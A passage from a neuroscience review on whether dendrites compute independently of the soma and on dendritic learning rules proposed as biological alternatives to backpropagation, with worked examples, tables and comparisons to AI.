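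To check whether measurement noise could explain the decline, the researchers compared neighbouring stretches of the same distant dendrite. These agreed with each other better than with the soma, so noise was not the main cause. However, the researchers name several causes that involve no local computation, such as passive loss of signal along the branch and variation in how far returning spikes travel.

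The recordings also showed two kinds of event that were probably dendritic spikes. Slow, large calcium events spread through the whole dendritic tree and contributed to the cell's tuning for place, but only occasionally created a new place field. Fast events were much larger in the dendrite than at the soma, which suggests that they began in the dendrite. The soma was often more active for a while after a fast event, but this extra activity was unrelated to the animal's location. The fast events were the most clearly local spikes in these cells, and they did not seem to encode location on their own.

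The two CA3 studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Noguchi and colleagues also found that dendrites matched the soma in familiar surroundings, and Raus Balind and colleagues' mice spent most of their time in two corridors they were learning or already knew. The methods also matter, because voltage imaging would detect a dendrite that is depolarized at a new location, while a calcium indicator would miss it if the depolarization let in little calcium.

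Dendrites can also have plenty of local activity while being coupled across the tree. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026), in *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics*, simulated a CA1 place cell and found that a few patterns shared across the tree dominated its voltage, even when local events were abundant in the distant dendrites. In the simulation, large currents at the tips often failed to reach the soma.

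### Inputs that fade on the way to the soma

In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss directly in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons, in the part of mouse cortex that processes touch. They used a voltage indicator to track the activity of basal dendrites and their spines, the small protrusions that hold most excitatory synapses, while recording from the soma of the same cell with an electrode. The spines were about 100 micrometres from the soma on average.

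| When the spine was active | Spine (mV) | Nearby dendrite (mV) | Soma (mV) | Soma as predicted for a passive cable (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soma at rest | 23.3 | 15.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| After a puff of air on the whiskers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Soma already depolarized by other input | 24.1 | 18.8 | 15.0 | – |

The numbers are average rises in voltage. When the soma was at rest, only about one fortieth of the signal reached it, and 80 percent of the spine events produced no detectable signal there. In the other direction, about 85 percent of somatic spikes produced a detectable signal in the spines and dendrites. This asymmetry helps explain why calcium imaging, which mainly detects large events, finds dendrites and soma so tightly coupled.

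The first row probably exaggerates the loss. Cornejo and colleagues selected moments when the soma was at rest, which excludes any spine event that noticeably depolarized it. The whisker test is less affected by this problem, and the voltage measured there was closer to the passive prediction, though still below it. The indicator was too noisy to detect the smallest synaptic events, so the team averaged over those that stood out. They also converted brightness to voltage with a scale obtained at the soma. The mice were anaesthetized, more deeply in the whisker test than in the recordings of spontaneous activity, and anaesthesia reduces the background of other inputs.

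A signal that stays in its branch is independent of the cell body, but the rest of the brain cannot respond to it. It can matter only if it adds to other inputs that arrive at about the same time, or if it changes the synapses where it occurs. Cornejo and colleagues favour the first possibility and conclude that these cells respond mainly to coincident inputs. That fits the view that a branch detects inputs that are active together, although a point neuron with a high threshold also ignores single inputs and responds to many at once.

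### A rule in the dendrites and a sound in the soma

The strongest evidence that separate dendritic signals contribute to a decision comes from Ning-long Xu's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained mice to classify tones as low or high by choosing left or right for water. The boundary between low and high switched between two frequencies without warning, so the correct choice for a tone between them depended on the current rule. The mice could discover that rule only from whether they got water. Training took about two months per mouse, according to Zheng (2026) in the *China Science Daily* report *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”*.

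The researchers imaged calcium in layer 5 cells of the auditory cortex that send output to deeper brain structures. They had labelled only a few cells, so they could match each apical dendrite to its soma and record both. Sound, rule and choice tend to vary together in a task like this, so the team separated them through the task design and a computational model (University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, *人脑为何比AI更灵活？*, 2026). The apical dendrites mainly carried information about the rule the mouse had inferred, while the somata carried more about the sound. Information about the choice appeared in both compartments (Jiang and Zheng, *新研究证实树突计算为认知灵活性在细胞层面信息处理基础*, 2026).

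The group then used light to activate SST interneurons, which inhibit the apical dendrites, while imaging the pyramidal cells. The choice signal at the soma became clearly weaker. Yuan Zhang, the first author, told Zheng that the difference between dendrite and soma had surprised the team, because the two had tended to agree in its earlier experiments, which involved no hidden rule. This is a second case, in a different brain area and task, in which dendrites and soma differ when the animal has to revise what it has learned.

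The intervention shows that input to the apical dendrites helps to produce the choice signal, but not that the dendrites do more than deliver that input. Inhibiting them would weaken the choice signal even if they were plain cables carrying a rule signal from elsewhere in the brain. Xu told Zheng that rule and sound together produce far more output than the sum of their separate effects, but a threshold at the soma can also produce this result, since two inputs that are each too weak to make a cell fire may do so together.

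Nor does combining the two signals require a dendrite. Number six tones from 1 to 6 by pitch, and suppose that the boundary lies at 2.5 under rule A and at 4.5 under rule B. Let x be the tone and let r be 0 under rule A and 1 under rule B. The correct answer is "high" whenever

x − 2r > 2.5

Tone 4 gives 4 under rule A, which counts as high, and 2 under rule B, which counts as low. Unlike the four-input task, this choice is linearly separable, so a single point neuron can make it with one weighted sum and one threshold if it receives a signal for pitch and a signal for the rule. Inferring the rule from earlier rewards is harder, but other cells may do that and send the result to the apical dendrites. A task in which the rule reversed the answer for every tone would be a better test, because no single weighted sum of pitch and rule could solve it.

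### How much independence the recordings establish

Recordings show that some distant dendrites of CA3 place cells can temporarily carry a different spatial pattern from the soma when a reward has moved or the environment is new. In one class of layer 5 cell in the auditory cortex, apical dendrites carry more information about an inferred rule than the somata do, at least in mice that have trained for weeks on changing rules. In familiar surroundings and simpler tasks, dendrites mostly match the soma, and neither movement nor visual input changed this in layer 5 cells of the visual cortex. All these results come from mice. Nobody has established what share of a cell's branches behaves differently from the soma in ordinary life, or whether this can happen in most pyramidal cells.

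Claims about computing power go well beyond this evidence. In *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, Losonczy told Halilovic that dendrites "dramatically expand" what a neuron can compute, but the experiment measured where and when dendrites were active, not computing capacity. If a soma has one spatial pattern and a distant dendrite has another, the cell holds two patterns at once, but two point neurons could do the same. Losonczy suspects, but has not shown, that the dendrites' branching hierarchy might give the brain more power than additional simple neurons would, which is the claim that would matter for a comparison with AI.

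Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) reports that Xu's group found that large AI models adjust to context by mechanisms very different from the brain's, but the group recorded from mice and tested no AI model. Xu suggests that artificial units with several compartments might use less energy and forget less, but this is a proposal for future work.

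Independence from the soma could still help learning. Yiota Poirazi, commenting on the CA3 study for Mesa, suggested that it may let a cell adapt quickly to a new environment without losing what it had learned before. Only one of these studies manipulated the coupling between dendrites and soma, and its results do not clearly favour that idea. When O'Hare and colleagues altered CA1 cells so that they released more calcium from their internal stores, dendrites and soma became more correlated, and the cells' place fields became wider and *more* stable over time. Internal calcium also affects how synapses change, so the greater stability may not have come from the coupling. A cleaner experiment would keep the dendrites coupled to the soma without changing anything else in the cell, then measure whether the mouse learned more slowly or forgot more.

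## Theories of how dendrites could guide learning

If a dendrite's voltage can differ from the soma's, its synapses can respond to two signals from the same cell. Several theories of learning build on this. In most of them, one compartment carries the neuron's activity and another carries information about how that activity should change. A neuron in the middle of a network needs that information to solve the credit assignment problem.

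### Why a brain cannot easily run backpropagation

Suppose neuron H excites two neurons in the next layer, A with a strength of 0.5 and B with a strength of 0.2. To improve the network's output, A should fire 2 units more and B should fire 4 units less. If the slope of H's output function is 1, backpropagation gives H the error

e = 0.5 · 2 + 0.2 · (−4) = +0.2

so H should fire slightly more. The calculation uses the strengths 0.5 and 0.2, but these belong to synapses on A and B, and nothing in H registers them. A and B can send axons back to H, but those axons form synapses of their own, with other strengths. If both had a strength of 0.35, H would receive 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7 and learn to fire less, which is the wrong direction. This is the weight transport problem. One proposed remedy, feedback alignment, keeps the backward strengths random and fixed, because the forward strengths tend to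 drift towards them during training. According to von Hünerbein and colleagues, it performs poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks.

Timing is the second problem. Because neurons respond with a lag, a synapse may combine an error signal that arrives late with activity from a different moment, and so change in the wrong direction. Tasks that unfold over time are harder still, because the standard form of backpropagation for these tasks stores the network's whole history and works through it in reverse.

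Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, describe two more obstacles. Training can turn a positive weight in an artificial network into a negative one, but an excitatory synapse in the brain cannot become inhibitory. Backpropagation also separates the forward pass from the backward pass, while neurons in the cortex receive sensory input and feedback all the time, so the two signals could mix.

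Simpler rules avoid these difficulties. A Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together, and needs no error signal. It can store memories and organize sensory maps, but it does not steer the early layers towards a goal. Galloni and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, using a Hebbian rule for the hidden layers and an error signal only for the top layer. Many hidden neurons came to respond to something like the average image of a digit, and the network classified poorly. A broadcast chemical signal for reward or surprise can improve on Hebbian learning, but such chemicals spread slowly and reach many cells at once.

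### A dendrite that predicts the soma

In 2014 Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn proposed a learning rule for a neuron with two compartments. Ordinary inputs reach the dendrite through synapses that can change, while a teaching signal reaches the soma through synapses that stay fixed. In the notation of von Hünerbein and colleagues, slightly adapted, each dendritic synapse changes by

Δw = η · [f(u) − f(v*)] · r

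Here u is the voltage of the soma, f converts a voltage into a firing rate, r is the firing rate of the input cell and η is the learning rate. The term v* is the voltage the soma would have if only the dendrite were driving it. This is lower than the dendrite's own voltage v, because some current leaks out of the soma. With voltages measured from rest,

v* = v · g_c / (g_c + g_l)

where g_c is the conductance between the two compartments and g_l is the conductance of the leak.

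Suppose g_c is three times g_l, so v* is three quarters of v. The inputs have raised the dendrite 8 millivolts above rest, so v* is 6 millivolts. A teaching signal holds the soma at 9 millivolts. If the cell fires 2 spikes per second for every millivolt, the soma fires at 18 spikes per second and the dendrite's prediction is 12, so the error is 6. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights change as follows.

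| Synapse | Input rate (spikes per second) | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 · 6 · 10 = +0.06 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.001 · 6 · 5 = +0.03 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

If each synapse adds its weight times its rate to the dendritic voltage, that voltage rises from 8 to 8.75 millivolts. The prediction rises from 12 to about 13.1 spikes per second, and the error shrinks from 6 to about 4.9. Without the teaching signal, the soma would have settled at 6 millivolts and both firing rates would have been 12 spikes per second, so no weight would have changed.

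This is the delta rule for a single neuron, with two of the cell's own voltages as the target and output. A synapse weakens if it is active while the soma fires less than predicted. *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* points out that the error never fully disappears when the neuron spikes, because the rule compares separate spikes with a smooth rate.

After training, the dendrite can drive the soma correctly without the teaching signal. Von Hünerbein and colleagues see a parallel in CA3, where a strong input from the dentate gyrus controls plasticity at the synapses between pyramidal cells. Inactivating that input impairs spatial learning but not later recall. This result is weak support for the specific learning rule, because any theory in which the input helps form memories but not recall them would predict it too.

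A more specific prediction is that activity in the dendrite and soma should become more alike as the animal learns. The CA3 voltage recordings by Noguchi and colleagues fit this only in part. In the Urbanczik–Senn rule, the teaching signal changes the soma's activity first and the dendrite follows. The recordings showed this order when a reward moved, but distant dendrites led in a new environment.

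*Learning of Precise Spike Times with Homeostatic Membrane Potential Dependent Synaptic Plasticity* objects that the model requires the dendrite to convert its voltage into a predicted firing rate but gives no explicit mechanism for doing so. The model also requires the dendrite to drive the soma without the soma's voltage spreading back into the dendrite, but the recordings by Cornejo and colleagues showed that real somatic spikes do invade dendrites.

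### Feedback within a single cell

Other theories treat the returning spike as useful. A neuron whose branches make their own spikes resembles a small network of point neurons. Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2011) argued in *Reinforcement learning in dendritic structures* that evolution would favor one such cell over several simple ones because a single cell has built-in feedback. When the soma fires, the spike travels back and immediately signals the cell's output to the branches. In the equivalent network, the output neuron would need extra connections back to every input neuron.

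The same team tested this idea in *Gradient estimation in dendritic reinforcement learning* (2012) by simulating a neuron that learned from reward. Under one rule, a synapse used the reward and events in its own part of the dendrite. Under another, it also used feedback from the soma, which could greatly improve learning. The team calls such feedback a key advantage over networks of point neurons, which can compute much the same things. This argument is stronger than one based on how many units a neuron can replace, because it concerns learning. However, the advantage is that the neuron needs less wiring, and a computer that simulates point neurons can pass the output's activity back to earlier units without a physical connection.

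Feedback within a cell also doesn't solve the harder part of credit assignment, which is supplying each neuron with a target, or at least a reward. For hidden neurons, the target has to come from elsewhere in the network.

ELiSE, a sequence-learning model by von Hünerbein and colleagues, gives hidden neurons their targets through sparse, fixed connections. These connections carry the desired output back to the neurons' somas with various delays, and the dendrites learn to reproduce it by the Urbanczik–Senn rule. Networks with only 30 hidden neurons learned long sequences in which the next item depended on more than the current one. Other biologically constrained models needed thousands of hidden neurons, but the comparison does not include networks trained by ordinary backpropagation.

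### Holding the error in the apical dendrite

In a second group of models, the apical dendrite receives feedback and the basal dendrites receive sensory input, roughly as the anatomy of pyramidal cells suggests. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards showed in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2016; journal version 2017) that a network of such neurons can learn useful features in several layers.

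One model, described by Pagkalos and colleagues, compares two phases. In the forward phase, the network responds to an image, and feedback from the output layer causes a long-lasting voltage rise, or plateau, in the apical dendrites of the layer below. In the target phase, a teaching current drives the correct output neuron, which changes the feedback and therefore the plateau. The difference between the two plateaus determines the direction in which the feedforward synapses change. The model keeps forward and backward signals separate, but each neuron has to retain the first plateau until the second arrives, and the whole network has to switch phases together.

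*Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (Sacramento and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that doesn't need this switching. It adds inhibitory interneurons that learn to cancel the feedback a pyramidal cell normally receives, so any feedback left uncanceled is the error.

Suppose neuron A normally fires at 10 and B at 20, and the backward synapses onto H happen to have the same strengths as the forward ones. H's apical dendrite then receives 0.5 · 10 + 0.2 · 20 = 9 units of excitation. The interneurons have learned to supply 9 units of inhibition, so the dendrite stays at zero. If a teaching signal raises A to 12 and lowers B to 16, the excitation becomes 0.5 · 12 + 0.2 · 16 = 9.2, while the interneurons still supply 9. The remaining +0.2 is exactly the error that backpropagation calculated for H. It also nudges H's firing, which passes a signal to the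 layer below. According to the companion preprint, *Dendritic error backpropagation* (2018), the interneurons gradually learn to cancel the new feedback as well, and learning stops.

The method matches backpropagation only if the teaching signal changes activity slightly, the interneurons cancel the feedback almost perfectly, and the backward connections resemble the forward ones in strength. In the original version, each input must also stay constant long enough for the network to settle. Von Hünerbein and colleagues say that the required match between interneurons and pyramidal cells is hard to reconcile with the evidence, even though excitation and inhibition are strongly correlated in the cortex. They also say it is unclear whether the method can carry useful errors across more than two areas.

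Later models relax some of these conditions. In one called latent equilibrium, a neuron's output depends on its voltage and on how fast the voltage is changing, f(u + τ · du/dt), where τ sets how far the output runs ahead of the voltage. A rising voltage produces a higher output before it reaches its final level, which compensates for the membrane's lag. The network no longer needs time to settle, and von Hünerbein and colleagues report that it can perform as well as an artificial network trained by backpropagation. Other models use random fluctuations in the neurons' activity to learn suitable strengths for the backward connections.

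### Sending activity and errors along one axon

A cell that holds an error in its apical dendrite has only one axon for sending both that error and its own activity to other cells. In 2021 Payeur and colleagues proposed that it could send both at once, because apical input can turn a single spike into a burst. In their scheme, the number of events (single spikes or whole bursts) conveys the cell's activity, and the fraction of those events that are bursts conveys the error.

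The receiving synapses have to separate the messages. Some synapses transmit less with each successive spike in a burst, so a burst has about the same effect as a single spike. In the model, these synapses carry signals up the hierarchy. Others transmit more with each successive spike, so bursts have a large effect and single spikes have almost none. The model uses these to carry signals down to apical dendrites.

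In simplified notation, the weights change by

Δw = η · (B − P · S) · E

where S is the number of events, B is the number of bursts, P is the usual share of bursts and E is a running average of recent input. If a cell produces 20 events and normally bursts in one fifth of them, 4 bursts are expected. Seven bursts would strengthen recently active synapses in proportion to 3, and two bursts would weaken them in proportion to 2.

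The original model needs separate learning phases to measure the usual share of bursts. A 2022 version by Greedy and colleagues avoids these phases by subtracting the expected bursts in the apical dendrite, much as Sacramento and colleagues' model subtracts expected feedback. How well burst coding would work with real spikes is uncertain. Von Hünerbein and colleagues report that the versions with individual spikes solved only small problems, such as exclusive-or. The larger networks that classified images used smooth average rates instead of spikes and received the two signals directly, so they did not have to separate them.

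### Dendritic target propagation

Galloni and colleagues tried to satisfy more biological constraints in one network. Their method, dendritic target propagation, uses separate excitatory and inhibitory cells whose synapses never change sign. According to von Hünerbein and colleagues, it still arrives at the same weight updates as the model by Sacramento and colleagues. The main network had two hidden layers, an output layer and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. Each hidden layer had 500 excitatory neurons, 50 interneurons that inhibited those neurons' somas and 50 that inhibited their apical dendrites.

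Learning from one image takes three steps.

1. The network responds to the image for 15 time steps. Excitatory feedback and inhibition meet in each apical dendrite and leave a net signal d. The inhibitory weights y, which are negative, change by Δy = −η · d · a, where a is the interneuron's activity. Inhibition therefore grows if d is positive and shrinks if it is negative, which pushes d towards zero.
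2. A teaching signal equal to the target minus the actual activity nudges the output neurons. The change travels down through the feedback connections. The interneurons have not learned to cancel it, so it leaves a new signal d̂ in the hidden neurons' dendrites.
3. The feedforward weights change by Δw = η · d̂ · g · a, where a is now the activity of the input cell and g is 1 if the receiving neuron is active and 0 if it is not.

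The interneurons were essential. When the synapses onto the dendrite-targeting interneurons kept their random starting strengths, cancellation was poor, the weight updates were poorly aligned with backpropagation's, and the network classified badly. A Hebbian rule for those synapses improved all three. The method was about as accurate as backpropagation on a second task, classifying points that lay along intertwined spirals.

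Galloni and colleagues also replaced the rule in step 3 with one that experimenters have observed in the hippocampus, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. It lets a dendritic calcium spike change synapses that were active up to several seconds earlier or later. Apart from constants and the dendritic signal, the change is

Δw ∝ (w_max − w) · T − w · s(T)

where w_max is the largest possible weight and T is a trace of the input's activity that fades over time. The function s rises from 0 to 1 even for a weak trace. For an input active during the calcium spike, T is 1 and the synapse strengthens if it is below half its maximum. If the trace has faded to 0.25, the synapse strengthens only if it is below one fifth of its maximum, and otherwise weakens. Some of these changes go in the opposite direction from backpropagation's, yet the network did about as well with this rule as with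 the simpler one. A rule based only on somatic activity, with no error signal, did worse. The network therefore needed information about the error but did not need to follow backpropagation exactly.

The method still requires a sensory learning step followed by a supervised one, although signals flow in both directions throughout. When the backward weights were random and fixed, the forward weights became less similar to them during training. Adding a learning rule for the backward weights improved the match. The researchers tuned learning rates and similar settings by testing 30,000 variants of each network.

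It also wasn't designed to need few examples. The digit networks trained on 20,000 or 50,000 labelled images, each shown once. Galloni and colleagues acknowledge that the more closely a method follows backpropagation, the more it will share backpropagation's weaknesses, including catastrophic forgetting. They leave it to future work to find out how brains learn from few examples and keep old memories.

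### Rules that aim for more than backpropagation

Some dendritic theories do aim directly at fast learning. Sivori and Fukai (2025), in *Transient boosting of action potential backpropagation for few-shot temporal pattern learning*, asked how a neuron could learn a repeated pattern hidden in noise without a teacher. The "backpropagation" in their title is the return of a spike into the dendrite, not the algorithm. Their neuron has a soma and one dendrite, and the basic rule changes each synapse in proportion to

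(Y − Ȳ) · PSP · ζ(w)

Y is a fading count of the soma's recent spikes and Ȳ is a slower average of Y, so the first term is positive when the cell has just become more active. PSP is the synapse's recent effect on the voltage, and ζ limits the growth of synapses that are already strong.

About 2,000 input cells fired at random, and three 100-millisecond patterns recurred among the noise. The neuron became selective for one of them after seven or eight exposures on average. When the researchers replaced the spike count with dendritic calcium, which a real synapse could detect, learning failed in the example they show. Learning recovered once each somatic spike briefly strengthened the connection from soma to dendrite, but no experiment has confirmed that this strengthening happens.

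Learning was faster still in a network of 500 neurons that already contained groups of strongly connected cells. On average these groups responded strongly from the start, and a few exposures made them selective. Groups with weak internal connections needed about as many exposures as a single neuron. Much of the speed therefore came from wiring that existed before learning, which resembles the prior knowledge that makes animals and artificial networks difficult to compare. Sivori and Fukai's task also differs from most tests of AI because any of the three patterns counted as a success and the neuron did not have to produce a particular response. They compared versions of their own neuron but did not test it against a network without dendrites. The version whose synapses had direct access to the soma's spikes separated the pattern from the noise best, and a program can give any simulated synapse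 that access.

Other models adjust how much a neuron learns from each error. Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe one in which the error signal is the gap between the stimulus and its predicted average, divided by the expected variance. A gap of 4 produces a signal of 2 if the variance is 2, but only 0.5 if the variance is 8. The cell therefore learns faster from surprises in a stable setting than in a noisy one. One set of interneurons subtracts the prediction in the dendrite, and another divides the result near the soma.

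A related family, deep feedback control, sends a correction from the output directly to all layers, where separate compartments keep it apart from the ordinary input. It approximates Gauss–Newton optimization, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes and so can need fewer steps than plain gradient descent. Both ideas could help a learner use its experience better, but a computer can also run the variance formula and Gauss–Newton optimization on point neurons. They would give dendrites an advantage over AI only if the dendritic versions did something the existing algorithms could not, and the modellers have not shown that.

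### Whether compartments are necessary

Von Hünerbein and colleagues call compartments necessary for learning that is powerful, fully local and free of separate phases. They reason that each neuron needs its own error signal to learn difficult tasks, and that a synapse can use only the signals present at its location when it changes. A neuron with a single voltage cannot hold both its activity and its error at once, and broadcast chemicals are too slow and unspecific to supply the error. The error signal therefore needs a separate place inside the neuron, which dendrites provide.

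If learning can happen in separate phases, a neuron can represent its activity in one phase and its error in another, as in some older models. The Bern group also considers other ways a neuron could keep these signals apart without separate compartments. Synapses tend to strengthen when calcium is above a certain level and weaken when it is below, so the distance from that level could serve as an error signal. Fast spikes and slower voltage changes could also carry different information through the same membrane. The group says nobody has shown that these mechanisms can handle deep credit assignment, but that does not prove that compartments are necessary.

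Some model circuits can learn without a separate compartment for the error. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite two examples. A 2017 model by Whittington and Bogacz uses separate error neurons instead of dendritic compartments, and its learning mirrors backpropagation. A 2023 model combined deep feedback control with local inhibition and no longer needed a dedicated error compartment. These models have biological problems of their own, but they suggest that dendrites are one of several good solutions.

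Nearly all these rules need only two or three compartments, whereas a pyramidal cell has dozens of branches, so the argument also leaves much of the dendritic tree unexplained. Von Hünerbein and colleagues speculate that finer divisions could keep errors for different senses or contexts separate, but their argument gives no reason to expect the cells that are hardest to imitate to be the best learners.

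### How much information a dendrite needs

A direct way to test these theories is to calculate the error each branch should receive and then see what happens when it receives less. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, did this for model neurons with branching trees. They proved that the exact gradient for a synapse splits into two factors:

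gradient = [x · R · (E − V)] × compartment error

The factors in brackets are available at the synapse: the input's activity x, the local input resistance R, and the difference between the branch's voltage V and the voltage E towards which the synapse pulls it. Only the compartment error has to come from elsewhere. It equals the error at the soma multiplied by the gain of each step from the branch to the soma, where the gain is how much a small voltage change in one compartment changes the voltage of the next.

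For example, if x = 1, R = 0.1, E = 1 and V = 0.3, the local factor is 0.07. If the error at the soma is 0.4 and the two steps have gains of 0.5 and 0.2, the compartment error is 0.04 and the gradient is 0.0028. A branch one step from the soma with a gain of 0.5 would have a compartment error of 0.2, five times as large.

Safaai and colleagues then restricted the feedback so that units at the soma stage received individual error signals, but all the branches in a layer received the same value, averaged over the neurons. They compared networks trained by this local rule, which included two extra factors that stabilize learning, with networks of the same structure trained by backpropagation.

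| Task | Backpropagation (% correct) | Local learning with restricted feedback (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.1 | 91.1 | 6.0 |
| Items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.9 | 83.8 | 5.1 |
| Figure-ground version of MNIST | 86.1 | 80.3 | 5.8 |

The gap came from the poor feedback, not from the local part of the rule. On handwritten digits, Safaai and colleagues gave each neuron its own error signal and repeated it across all 13 compartments of the neuron's dendritic tree. Accuracy rose from 90.8 to 97.2 percent in networks with shunting inhibition, which divides the voltage in a branch, and from 91.6 to 97.1 percent in networks with subtractive inhibition. Accuracy improved in all 15 pairs of runs for each network type. Backpropagation reached 97.0 percent in a matched test, so the remaining difference was negligible.

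This supports the premise that learning needs errors specific to each neuron. It also suggests that branches do not need errors of their own, at least on an easy task with small, regular trees. A computer calculated the neuron-specific errors from the network's output, so the experiment does not show that a brain could produce them. Safaai and colleagues leave open where such errors would come from in a brain, though Francioni and colleagues have looked for neuron-specific signals in the dendrites of learning mice.

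On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs in ten categories, restricted feedback reached only 29.7 percent accuracy, compared with 49.5 percent for backpropagation in the same kind of dendritic network. Giving each compartment its exact error raised accuracy to 47.2 percent. The backpropagation score is itself low, and the researchers do not present the network as a competitive image classifier. But the gap is larger than on digits, which suggests that local methods that do well on digits may fall well behind on harder problems.

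The team had expected shunting inhibition to help. Shunting lowers R along the path to the soma, which changes how large an error each branch should receive. If it made these errors more alike, a shared signal would be a better approximation. In three early pairs of trained networks, the local weight changes in the branches agreed better with the exact gradient when inhibition was shunting. The average agreement was 0.16 with shunting and 0.03 without, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In five new pairs, the figures were 0.155 with shunting and 0.164 without, so the benefit had disappeared. With matched starting conditions, the two kinds of network were equally accurate under one method of setting the initial values, and the one without shunting was slightly more accurate under another.

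One result suggests that dendritic structure could make poor feedback less harmful. Dendritic networks trained with random, fixed feedback from the output scored 25 to 28 points below their own backpropagation results on handwritten digits, while a network of point neurons scored about 40 points below its own. This could matter a great deal in a brain with only crude feedback, but it matters much less to a developer who can avoid the drop by using backpropagation.

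### Why AI has less need of these rules

Most of these models are judged against backpropagation. Sacramento and colleagues approximate it, Galloni and colleagues check how closely their weight updates match it, and Safaai and colleagues measure the accuracy lost by departing from it. Computers already run backpropagation exactly, and a program can store each unit's activity and error as separate numbers, so it doesn't need a dendritic compartment to keep them apart.

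If these theories are correct, dendrites may be a large part of what lets brains learn, but they solve a problem that current AI does not have. Galloni and colleagues do not claim that their method needs less experience or forgets less than the best methods for point neurons, and Sivori and Fukai did not make that comparison.

The main reply is that local learning could save energy. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that much of the energy AI uses goes into moving information between separate parts of the hardware, which nonlocal algorithms require. Backpropagation has to store the activities from the forward pass until the errors arrive, and for tasks that unfold over time it has to store a whole sequence of them. A chip whose synapses changed using only nearby signals could avoid much of this data movement. It could also learn continuously from input that cannot be paused, which would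 be useful for a device that has to adapt while in use.

These theories have some practical support. Pagkalos and colleagues describe a system that Gao and colleagues built in 2022 around the learning rule of Guerguiev and colleagues. The system computes errors locally, so it can keep its data on the chip, which greatly reduced its energy use. Such examples are still small. Most brain-inspired chips that perform complex tasks rely on a separate computer to update their weights, and von Hünerbein and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations of a true advantage for neurons with compartments are scarce. None of these demonstrations so far includes elaborate tasks learned on the chip itself.

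Local learning on a chip may not require anything like a dendrite either. The Bern group notes that engineers can give an artificial neuron several outputs, negative firing rates and signals with many levels. These features are easy to implement in silicon but unavailable or unknown in biology. A designer could keep errors separate from activity by adding a second wire.

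## Experiments on learning animals: teaching signals, separate memories and learning from one trial

Several teams have followed the dendrites of the same neurons for days or weeks while mice learned, and some have interfered with those dendrites to see whether learning suffered. Dendritic activity that changes with performance suggests that a learning brain uses its dendrites. If learning fails when the dendrites are disabled, the brain probably needs them. To show that dendrites are better than an alternative, an experiment would also have to include a learner without them, and no animal experiment has done this.

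### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects

A teaching signal is hard to recognize without knowing what each neuron should be doing. Valerio Francioni told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that brain recordings from someone learning the piano would show changes, but not which neurons to adjust to improve their playing. Francioni and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they decided what each neuron did. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and the preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, gives the details.

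The team chose eight or ten layer 5 neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory, and divided them at random into two equal sets called P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in P+ turned the stripes towards a target angle and activity in P− turned them away. The mouse earned sugar water if the stripes reached the target within 28 seconds. The researchers set the target so that random fluctuations would turn the stripes to it in about half of all trials.

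Six mice succeeded in 63 percent of trials during the first eight days and 80 percent during the next six. They improved mainly by reducing activity in the P− cells, while P+ activity stayed about the same. The two sets of cells were intermingled and equally active at the start, so the mice could not have solved the task by raising or lowering activity in the whole area.

To find out what the dendrites contributed, the team imaged each cell's apical dendrite at two depths, close to the soma (as a stand-in for the soma itself) and just below the tuft. As in earlier recordings, nearly all events appeared at both depths. The researchers therefore compared the sizes of the events. For each neuron they fitted a straight line that predicted the size of a dendritic event, d, from the size of the somatic event, s, and calculated what was left over:

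residual = d − (α + βs)

Suppose the line for one cell has α = 0 and β = 0.8. A somatic event of size 10 then predicts a dendritic event of size 8. A dendritic event of size 11 would give a residual of +3, meaning the dendrite amplified the event, while one of size 6 would give a residual of −2, meaning the event was weaker than predicted. Fitting the line removes any linear relationship between the residual and the size of the somatic event, so the residual cannot simply be a copy of the soma's signal.

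It could still have been noise, but two tests found real, though weak, signals. In the first, the researchers used the activity of the surrounding neurons in the two seconds before each event to predict whether that event would be amplified. The relationship was significant in only about a fifth of 466 neurons. In those cells the prediction was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and selecting the cells in which the method worked will have raised that figure somewhat. In the second test, the combined residuals of many cells distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63 percent accuracy just after the outcome and 57 percent just before it.

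More importantly, the signal had opposite signs in the two sets of neurons. The table shows the average residuals, in standard deviations.

| Neurons | While the error was falling | While the error was rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 |

A single signal broadcast to all cells would have moved both rows in the same direction. The pattern appeared in all six mice, although the two sets differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations. This is the best evidence so far that cortical dendrites receive vectorized signals.

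However, the signals do not match those of standard backpropagation. Let a be the activity of P+ minus that of P−, and let T be the target, so the error is T − a. To minimize the squared error, backpropagation would send the P+ cells a signal proportional to T − a and the P− cells the negative of that signal. A P+ cell would then receive a positive signal whenever the stripes were short of the target, whichever way they were moving. The recorded signals depended on the direction of movement, so they tracked changes in the error rather than the error itself.

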